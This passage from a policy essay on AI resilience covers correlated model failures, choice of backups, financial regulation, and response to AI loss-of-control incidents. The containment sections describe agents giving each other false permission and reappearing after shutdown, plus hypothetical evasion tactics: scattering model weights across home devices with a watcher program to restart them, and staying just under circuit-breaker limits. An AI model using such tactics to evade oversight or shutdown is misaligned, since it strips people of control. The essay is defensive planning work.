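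A hospital with one model provider breaks the rule if any essential function stops when the provider does. It doesn't have to keep every function running at full speed, as long as it decides in advance which ones are essential. A payment network that uses one provider's model to check every payment for fraud has a harder choice when the model goes down, because approving everything would let fraud through and refusing everything would block legitimate payments. If it has kept a simple set of rules as a backup, it can approve small payments from cards with a normal history and hold the rest.

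A buyer needs less spare capacity when it spreads its work over more providers. If two providers share the work equally, each must be able to carry all of it, so the buyer needs twice the capacity it normally uses. With three providers it needs one and a half times as much, and with five it needs one and a quarter. These figures assume that the remaining providers have room when one fails. Suppose one provider handles 60 per cent of all hospitals' AI work and the others handle 40 per cent. If the largest one fails and every hospital switches, the others face two and a half times their usual load. Each hospital could therefore pass the N−1 test on its own and still lose service when all of them switch at once. Only someone who can see the whole sector, usually a regulator, can test for this.

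The rule also depends on counting components correctly. Two models in the same cloud region count as one component if the region fails, and two suppliers whose products call the same model count as one if that model fails.

### How failures spread between networks

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this as two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. The model starts by destroying some nodes at random, along with their partners. This cuts some surviving nodes off from the main connected part of their network, and those count as failed too. Their partners then fail, which cuts off more nodes, and this repeats until the failures stop or nothing is left.

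If the nodes in a single random network have *k* links on average, the network holds together as long as more than 1/*k* of them survive. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before it falls apart, but the interdependent pair can lose only 39 per cent. The pair also fails with less warning, dropping from about 31 per cent of nodes working to none, whereas a single network shrinks gradually towards nothing.

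Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random damage. But they make an interdependent pair of networks more fragile, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it.

These results come from a model, and real networks aren't random. Many real nodes also have some supply of their own, such as a hospital with a diesel generator. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, also considers networks that only partly depend on each other. If the original equations are adapted so that only some nodes need a partner, and the same share of nodes in each network fails at the start, the sudden collapse disappears once fewer than a third of the nodes are dependent. So it helps a whole sector if most hospitals can run for a while without the shared service, even if some can't.

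An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, shows how far a fault can spread within one supplier. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, fourteen and a half hours. It started in the system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates these addresses in case one fails, but two of them interfered with each other and left an address record empty. This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices add complexity.

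The database had problems for less than three hours, but other AWS services depended on it, including the one that starts new servers. Vonng, an engineer who reviewed AWS's account, notes that new servers failed to launch from 2:25 to 10:36 a.m., and that connection errors in the service that spreads traffic between servers lasted until after 2 p.m. Thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

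Some customers had planned to move their work elsewhere but found that they couldn't. Akamai, an AWS competitor with reason to dwell on this, reports that the customers' written instructions for switching over depended on AWS control functions that were also down. The mistake is easy to make, though, and crossing out the cloud region on paper should reveal it.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

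A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables several components, which can include backups. Even a small share of such failures can make losing both a system and its backup much more likely. Suppose a hospital's main system and its backup are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If 10 per cent of each system's failures instead come from a cause that hits both, that cause alone takes both down 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining independent failures overlap another 0.008 per cent of the time. Together, these leave the hospital without either system about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as with independent failures.

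| Share of failures from a common cause | Two systems both down | Three systems all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Adding a third system hardly helps once a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Cutting that proportion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the time when a system and its backup are both down more than fivefold, and may only require moving the backup to another cloud region or giving it a separate login system. At PocketOS, a single command deleted both the database and its backups, so the proportion was 100 per cent for that kind of failure.

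### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Failures in software are harder to separate, because two programs can contain the same mistake without sharing any equipment. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the machine acts on the majority's answer. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing it with each other. Then they ran every program on the same million random inputs.

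Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If the rest had failed independently, two or more programs would have failed together on roughly 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. Many of the mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from different universities also often failed on the same inputs. The programmer with the most experience of this type of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

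Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it was useless, and they had tested only one problem.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test the students had faced. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size.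 Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, but nearly all the others failed on around 419 inputs, almost certainly because two of their three members had made the circle mistake. Voting protects very well against a rare bad program (the worst one failed on more than 10,000 inputs) but not against a mistake that most members of a group share.

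*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure, or some 340,000 years.

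### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share more mistakes than human programmers do. Researchers call dependence on one model or on several that behave alike *monoculture*, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting among several AI-written programs improves correctness. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions that passed a basic check were fully correct 88 per cent of the time on average, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That was only 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30 per cent when all the versions came from the same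 model. Changing the model helped most, while different instructions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a program must handle, where a buyer most wants a backup. Most of the models were small or old by the time the study came out.

The results for other tasks are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging three models at that correlation reduces the variance of the error by about 15 per cent, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 53 per cent.

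In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84 per cent, below the best single model at 91 per cent, although for 98 per cent of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. The comparison favours the single model a little, since nobody knows which model is best until after the test. A vote among the three strongest models might also have beaten a vote among all 15.

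Studies conflict on whether models' errors overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and if a strong model still gets it wrong, one of them is probably very tempting, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. The first study also measured whether models chose the same wrong option, while the second measured whether they failed the same test.

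*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) objects more generally that any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the researchers include. Even independent models will make some of the same mistakes, just as two good students who never met will both miss the hardest questions. This objection matters for finding out whether training makes models alike, but much less for choosing a backup. Knight and Leveson pointed out that why programs fail on the same input is irrelevant in operation, so the hospital needs to know only how often both models are wrong on its own scans.

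*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a more useful measure of two models' independence than counting the companies behind them: among the cases in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A hospital could calculate this from a few hundred old scans whose diagnoses are now certain and choose the pair with the lowest figure, provided that both models are accurate enough. It should repeat the calculation when either model changes.

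Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine decisions such as hiring and lending and conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm everywhere either fail or aren't decisive. They doubt, for example, that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. Their argument is about how algorithms treat individuals, so even if it is right, it doesn't settle how severe the failures of a shared algorithm would be. If ten banks use ten credit models that each fail badly once in ten years, on average one bank is in trouble each year. If all ten use the same model, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen in one year, when no healthy bank is left to take over the loans.

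Shared mistakes also weaken AI systems that check other AI systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one family of models writes, defends and tests. Security depends on these stages failing independently, but models from the same family are likely to miss the same flaw at each stage. The paper also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A company that wants a second opinion on code should therefore not get it from a model in the same family as the one that wrote the code.

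### Choosing a backup

A backup that protects against outages may not protect against errors. Two providers may rarely be down at the same time and still give the same wrong diagnosis, so for each type of failure, a planner should separately estimate the portion that the providers share.

| Backup | What it protects against | What it may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud company | An outage at one cloud company | Every error the model makes | A second contract |
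| Another developer's model | Outages and bad updates at one developer | Many wrong answers, chips, identity service | Testing every task on both |
| Simple fixed rules | Nearly all model errors | Data, power, identity service | Lower accuracy, upkeep |
| People working by hand | Most digital failures | Staff who are also needed elsewhere | Wages and practice |

Another developer's model is the obvious backup and often a good one. Shelby recommends writing applications so that they reach any model through a common interface, which makes it easier to replace a provider. That interface is a new shared component, so it should be simple. A backup that has never handled live work is unlikely to be ready when the main model fails. Continuously sending it a small share of the normal work, say 5 per cent, shows whether it still works.

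Each additional provider reduces outages by much less than the one before. If, as in the earlier figures, each provider is down 1 per cent of the time and a tenth of failures are shared, the first backup cuts a hospital's time without any AI from about 88 hours a year to nine and a half. If each extra provider costs $300,000 a year, that is about $3,800 for each hour avoided. A third provider saves only another 42 minutes a year, at more than $400,000 an hour. The hospital would do better to spend that money on a backup that doesn't use AI.

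Building alternative software used to be too expensive for most organisations. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced that cost. Language models have not made it cheaper to find out whether the versions fail independently.

Fixed rules are less accurate than a good model, but they make different mistakes and run on an ordinary computer. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its payment-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules, it can't do without the model, and he suggests that it may need to maintain a set of rules as a fallback. Those rules need regular updates because fraud changes, and old rules can miss new kinds.

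Manual work is the most independent backup and the easiest to lose without noticing. According to Shelby, firms routinely name human oversight as their answer to AI failure, but it works as a fallback only if the people are there, still know how to work without the AI, and practise often enough. Otherwise, he calls the fallback "fictional". In another of his examples, a contact centre backs up an AI assistant, and managers may cut the centre's staff because the assistant works so well. Skills can also fade quickly, as with the doctors who became worse at finding tumours within months of starting to use AI.

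A manual backup also needs enough capacity for the essential work. Suppose a hospital pharmacy checks 2,000 prescriptions a day with AI, 1,000 of them urgent, and could check 1,200 a day by hand. In an outage, the pharmacists can check all the urgent ones, but 800 others pile up each day. After three days, 2,400 are waiting, and if the AI can check 2,600 a day once it returns, clearing them takes four more days. If the hospital has halved its number of pharmacists, they can check only 600 a day, and 400 urgent prescriptions go unchecked every day. Working one shift in twenty by hand to maintain the pharmacists' skills would reduce this pharmacy's output by only about 2 per cent.

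In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, forced many hospitals and pharmacies in the United States back to manual processes. They could work this way only because some people still knew how.

### More systems, more to attack

The main objection to adding systems is that each one is another target. If a hospital gives patient records to two providers, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach, the yearly chance of at least one breach is almost 4 per cent. Extra software can also fail without being attacked. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can make hardware less reliable overall, because there are more parts to go wrong.

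The case against adding backups is strongest for systems that can do harm by acting, because each backup can also cause that harm. Suppose two agents each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of making a disastrous payment, and a tenth of these failures come from a shared cause. If either agent can pay on its own, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.9 per cent. If both must approve every payment, it is 0.11 per cent. But a fault in either agent can then stop payments, so the firm has fewer disasters and more interruptions.

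Stopping a system when two programs disagree is worthwhile if stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two different programs control some of the moving surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differ too much for too long, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the crew to fly on and land. In the railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A pharmacy could similarly send a prescription to a pharmacist whenever two models disagree, though this would still miss cases in which both models make the same mistake.

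For systems that must keep running, the better option is a standby that can't act until it is needed. Staff keep it up to date, test it with artificial records, and release its passwords only when they switch over. This adds a few minutes to the switch and makes it depend on whoever holds the passwords, so those people also belong on the dependency map. Backups that use fixed rules or paper forms add the least for an attacker to exploit.

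### Financial rules and services that stay up while giving wrong answers

Financial firms in Britain and the European Union already have to do much of this. Under the British rules, as Shelby describes them, a bank must identify its important business services, set an *impact tolerance* (the most disruption it could tolerate) for each, and map everything each service depends on. It must then show that it could stay within those tolerances in a severe but plausible scenario. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has similar requirements for testing, reporting incidents and managing outside suppliers.

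Neither set of rules was written for AI, but Shelby argues that both cover any AI system that supports such a service. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan AI-specific rules. The British Treasury can also designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the whole financial system, which brings them under direct supervision. In July 2026 Shelby still described large AI and cloud companies as likely to be designated in the future. Direct supervision is the best remedy for the sector-wide overload described earlier, because no single bank knows how many others rely on the same model.

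Firms usually state the tolerances as a length of time, such as four hours without payments, which misses AI services that keep answering on time while their answers get worse, like the credit model whose firm moved into a new group of customers. Shelby calls such a service "continuously available and continuously wrong". It never breaches a tolerance stated in hours, and a backup doesn't help if the switch to it waits for an outage.

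A firm can enforce the limit on inaccuracy that he recommends by regularly giving the model questions whose answers staff already know. It needs enough questions to tell a real decline from chance. If a model that normally gets 2 per cent wrong starts getting 4 per cent wrong, the expected number of errors on 200 test questions a day rises from 4 to 8, which could easily be bad luck. With 1,000 questions it rises from 20 to 40, which is very unlikely to be chance, so the firm would know within a day and could switch to its backup. The questions have to include the new kinds of case that the model now handles, or the test will miss the problem, just as a rollout to old customers would.

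Removing single points of failure and adding independent backups is harder when the model belongs to someone else. Shelby notes that an outside provider may change a model without notice, and its customers can't inspect it to see what changed. Customers may be tempted to have another company's model grade the answers, which is cheaper than paying people to write correct ones. If both models make the same mistake, the grader will accept it.

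## Stopping an incident and restoring what was lost

A backup keeps a service running, but somebody still has to stop the failure and repair the damage. Responders call a failure in progress an *incident*. Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control incident into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a similar, older sequence for computer security, which adds a final review. All these steps depend on people still being able to regain control, however difficult or expensive that may be.

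| Step | Who must be able to act | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone who sees a warning sign | Monitoring, and a direct line to someone who can stop the system |
| Verification | A duty officer with a deadline | Written thresholds, and records the system cannot alter |
| Containment | The operator for its own systems, the government for networks and power | Tested shutdown methods, legal powers, reserves |
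| Removal of the threat | Investigators who can keep systems switched off | A list of where every copy runs, and clean software stored offline |
| Recovery | The people responsible for each service, in an agreed order | Backups, trained staff, a map of dependencies |
| Review | Investigators who do not work for the operator | Preserved records and a legal duty to hand them over |

The middle column is a judgement about who should act, which governments have mostly not settled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes the US government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves open questions about authority.

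### Detection and verification

OpenAI had warnings weeks before it halted its agents in July 2026, but none reached anyone who was able to stop the tests and thought they should be stopped. An organisation can avoid this by letting whoever sees a warning sign pause the system, and by requiring someone more senior to justify switching it back on.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice an incident before the developer does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), points out that detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model and run it where nobody is watching. The report recommends giving developers' employees protected channels for reporting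 problems to the government.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will probably emerge gradually, and grades its severity by level. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a government that uses such a scale should issue its orders at the lower levels.

Alarms are hard to verify because real incidents are rare. Suppose a country checks its most important AI systems once a day, and the check catches 99 per cent of real incidents but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If a real incident happens once in ten years, only about 21 per cent of alarms are real. If a second, unrelated check confirms every real incident and wrongly confirms one false alarm in twenty, about 84 per cent of the alarms it confirms are real.

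Officials should require stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. A one-in-five chance that an incident is happening justifies pausing a single system for an hour, but is far too low to justify cutting off a city's power. Measures that cause little disruption and can be reversed should start while the checking continues. If the duty officer can't rule out an incident by the deadline, the system should stay paused.

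Officials verifying an incident also need to know what would count as an emergency, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) had already recommended that governments and companies agree in advance how to decide that a cyberattack is serious enough to activate their joint plans. One possible threshold is the minimum that *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets for an AI catastrophe, which is dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. California's Senate Bill 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster plan use similar levels. These levels are useful for deciding which forecasts to take seriously, but a government that waited for the deaths to occur would respond too late.

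When an incident crosses borders, someone must also decide when to involve other governments. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and describes testing them on real incidents. The British policy institute Chatham House recommends that bodies such as the United Nations prepare crisis tools for particular situations in advance, because states would take too long to improvise them and may never agree on a comprehensive treaty.

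### Three classes of containment

Containment ends a system's ability to operate freely, even if the system survives. Gruetzemacher observes that AI operating at a global scale depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, and he lists these roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do. He then defines three classes of containment by how much of this infrastructure they restrict.

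| Class | Scope | Measures for accidental incidents | Measures for adversarial incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, approval by a person | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of the national network | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint action with other countries |
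| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

An incident is accidental if it arises from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and adversarial if an AI system is deliberately undermining human control. In an accidental incident, such as several firms' purchasing agents bidding up each other's prices, cutting the connection between the agents stops the increases, and none of them tries to reconnect. Automatic circuit breakers suit such cases because they act faster than people can and staff can easily reset them after a false alarm.

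An adversarial system can adapt to a breaker by learning the limit and staying just below it, or by behaving well until the breaker resets. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends planned escalation for adversarial incidents, an idea he adapts from nuclear strategy. Responders take increasingly severe measures, each needing approval at a higher level than the last, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 needs the highest political authority. He generally advises against automatic triggers for class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

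In the first hours, responders may not know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. OpenAI's agents worked together and gave each other false permission, which looks adversarial, but they were apparently trying to find out how a test was scored. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap and leaves open how to tell them apart. Until responders know, they could have the system stopped automatically, as for an accident, and require a person to decide whether to restart it, as for an adversary.

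He suggests that a class of containment is justified once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage from the containment. If this means damage already done, officials who follow the rule will act too late against any incident that keeps growing. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage and the total doubles every day, while a class 1 shutdown would cost $100 billion. Under the rule, officials would wait almost a week and the total cost would be about $200 billion, compared with about $104 billion if they acted after two days. They should compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage still to come, which requires a forecast that will often be wrong.

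Class 1 measures also assume that the system runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices. He expects that an incident too big for one data centre will usually involve far more than two or three data centres, so officials may have to go directly from a local response to a national one.

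In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer examined more drastic options, such as a global internet shutdown, for a system that has already spread around the world. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that sudden action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient. This is a strong argument for containing a system while it still depends on a few known machines.

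### Removing the threat before restarting

Containment stops the harm from growing, but the cause may still be there. If officials reconnect the networks while a copy of the system survives, they face the same threat again after a costly shutdown, and the system may have learned how they respond. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI. The company rebuilt a software service and resumed testing on it, and its agents got back online the next day.

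Gruetzemacher describes how an adversarial system could prepare for containment by splitting the data that make up its model across thousands of home devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that officials are relaxing containment, the program would reassemble the model and restart it.

A search for hidden copies of a system has to be almost perfect if any one copy could restart it. Suppose there are 1,000 copies. If the search finds each copy with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of finding them all is about 0.004 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it is still only 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding them all, investigators would need the chance of missing each copy to be no more than about one in 20,000. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model scattered over home devices would need excessive computation and run very slowly, so controlling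 the machines that could run it at full speed may be more realistic than finding every copy.

Vermeer also considered AI tools that would hunt down a rogue system or compete with it for computing resources, but he called them speculative and warned that people could lose control of them too. The surest alternative is to keep some containment measures indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this after anything short of a near-existential disaster. More practically, he proposes that AI data centres have a "safe mode", in which machines run with limited functions while investigators check them. Officials could restore services in stages, for example by reconnecting power while networks stay down.

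Pressure to declare the threat over will increase with each day of a shutdown. The operator loses money during that time, so someone else should make the decision. That person needs a list of every place the system ran and every credential it could have used, and investigators can't reconstruct one quickly if nobody kept it. After OpenAI reported shutting down the models most responsible for the July attack, it found another version running.

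### Harm from the response

A shutdown can kill people even if it works. The August 2003 blackout lasted little more than a day in New York City, and researchers estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths there. A class 2 shutdown could last much longer and affect billions of people.

If leaders expect a shutdown to be disastrous, they will put off ordering one. Suppose they believe an uncontained incident would kill ten million people, while a shutdown would stop it but kill one million. On average, the shutdown saves lives only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10 per cent. If reserves reduced the shutdown's death toll to 100,000, the threshold would be 1 per cent. If the estimated chance doubled every six hours as evidence mounted, it would reach the lower threshold about 20 hours before the higher one.

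This doesn't mean leaders should order a shutdown whenever an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Of every 100 such alarms, 99 would be false, and each unnecessary shutdown would still kill 100,000 people. A hostile government could also fake an incident to provoke a shutdown. Verification is just as necessary when reserves make a shutdown less deadly.

Gruetzemacher adds that preparations may deter an AI system from seeking control, since it would be less sure that a takeover would work and could expect people to respond forcefully. This deterrence depends on the system weighing its chances as he assumes, and the system could also wait. The case for reserves holds without this argument, because reserves would also help in a storm, a war or an ordinary blackout.

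The reserves have to last until investigators remove the threat and engineers restart the services. If removal takes ten days and the restart takes four, people need two weeks of supplies, and a household with three days of food and water will run out early.

Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on this research. Some countries do have conventional reserves. Switzerland, for example, requires companies to hold months of staple foods, fuel and some medicines. Towns also need local stockpiles, paper lists and shops that can take cash or record debts by hand, so that reserves can reach people when ordering and payment systems are down.

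Gruetzemacher identifies medicine supply as another concern but doesn't offer a plan. A basic plan would include stocks of drugs that patients can't safely stop taking, such as insulin, and printed lists of people who depend on ventilators or dialysis. Hospitals need generators and contracts for fuel deliveries that don't rely on the internet.

The best way to prepare for a power shutdown may be to make it smaller. If engineers can disconnect data centres separately, officials may never have to cut off homes and hospitals. A country also needs power stations that can start without electricity from the grid, and crews who can reach each other when telephones fail. Gruetzemacher notes that gas supplies may be particularly vulnerable in cold countries in winter. A shutdown plan that people could survive in summer may therefore be deadly in winter.

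### Recovery and review

In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including almost all the servers that stored the master records of who could log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. Maersk flew the copy to Britain and rebuilt its network of about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The rebuild would have taken much longer without that copy, so every company needs to deliberately keep one where malware can't reach it.

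Each service has to come back after the ones it depends on. Staff can't log in before the identity service works, and pumps can't run before the power returns. Class 1 and 2 incidents are harder to recover from because people have to repair the damage done by containment as well as by the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that a country prepared well enough to keep people fed can concentrate on restoring government, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains.

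He also argues that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure quickly but concentrates power or removes future options. Suppose a government hands its payment system to the only company able to restart it, under a contract that makes the company impossible to replace. Payments resume within days, but the government has less control over the system than before. Emergency contracts and powers should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them.

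Wiping a machine removes both the threat and the record of what the threat did, so responders in a hurry may destroy evidence needed for the review. They should first copy the records and store them where neither the operator nor the AI can alter them.

### Plans from RAND, Apollo Research and Singapore

Existing plans cover stopping an incident in more detail than recovering from it. Somani and colleagues concentrate on detection, escalation and containment, and their main recommendations offer little on how to restore services. They ask developers to write clear escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and governments to consider requiring incident reports. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

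Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, would set limits before an incident on where organisations deploy an AI system, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do. These limits should take into account that an advanced system might persuade its users to relax them. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to erode the limits. Society would then have to hold the danger in what they call "perennial suspension", using tests, monitoring, controls and "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". They don't work out those plans.

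Their plan fits permanent exposure better than Somani and colleagues' does, because it assumes that the danger persists. A system's risk changes whenever it gains new abilities, uses or permissions, so officials have to keep checking it after they approve it. But Somani and colleagues' advice on escalation is more useful to a government that needs to know whom to call on the first night of an incident.

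The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that preventing harm was not enough. For cyberattacks, its priorities include repairing software flaws in critical infrastructure faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. For biological threats, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this would prevent a repeat or shorten the next incident, and a research agenda doesn't assign responsibilities. A government that followed all three documents would still have to decide in what order to restart services, how to supply people in the meantime and who can declare the threat over.

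The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, judged that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. The lack of testing is the more serious problem, because nobody can tell whether a plan would work just by reading it.

### Testing whether recovery works

Some exercises test whether leaders can make decisions during an incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can reveal missing powers and confused responsibilities, but they can't show whether a hospital could restore its records. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing an approved plan, training people to use it, recording the lessons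 and keeping the plan up to date.

GitLab, a company that hosts software code, learned in 2017 that having backups doesn't guarantee being able to restore from them. After an engineer deleted the live database by mistake, the company found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy the engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier.

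A timed restoration drill would have found this. Staff start with empty machines, restore a service from its backups and check that the restored records are correct. They should stop the clock only when users can do their work again. In the 2025 AWS outage, the first component recovered many hours before that point. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should be run without the person who knows the system best.

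A few successful drills are weak evidence that recovery will be reliably fast. If a hospital restores its records within eight hours in all of ten realistic drills, it can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 74 per cent of recoveries would be that fast. It would need 59 successful drills in a row to have the same confidence about 95 per cent of recoveries. The hospital should therefore also record how long the slowest drill took and why. Faster recovery also helps society, which is more vulnerable to a new failure while it is still repairing the last one.

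Organisations also need to practise working without AI for longer than an ordinary outage lasts. After an adversarial incident, the AI may have to stay off for weeks while investigators search for copies. Suppose a benefits office receives 500 claims a day and can decide 350 by hand. A one-day exercise would leave a backlog of 150 claims, which looks manageable, but ten working days would leave 1,500 and a six-week shutdown 4,500. A ten-day exercise would also show whether tired staff make more mistakes and whether they postpone difficult claims.

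Finally, someone has to check that people have regained control over decisions as well as services. The benefits office might have its AI running again in three days, but by then the staff who used to handle appeals may have left, and only the supplier may be able to change the rules. An auditor can test this by adding 100 wrong decisions to the cases that staff review and counting how many they overturn. The office can also order a small change to the rules and measure the time until the AI applies it. It should run both tests before any incident to get a baseline. If staff overturned 70 of the wrong decisions before the incident and 30 afterwards, the office has lost some control over its decisions, even if it pays every claim on time.

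## Learning from failures that were survived

Recovery returns people to where they were before a failure, but the fault that caused it may still be there. If nobody fixes it, the next failure is as dangerous as the last, and even a small constant danger eventually proves fatal. Ideally, each failure that society survives lowers the risk from later ones. A failure can reveal a fault that nobody knew about, which is how trial and error works in Wildavsky's account. It can also push people to fix a fault they already knew about. For example, a company that has just lost its database will pay for the separate backup its engineers asked for a year ago.

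Jackson suggests that the minor AI incidents so far could be a good sign, because failed experiments are part of learning to use any new technology. He adds that nobody knows how much harm the learning will involve.

### How fast the danger has to fall

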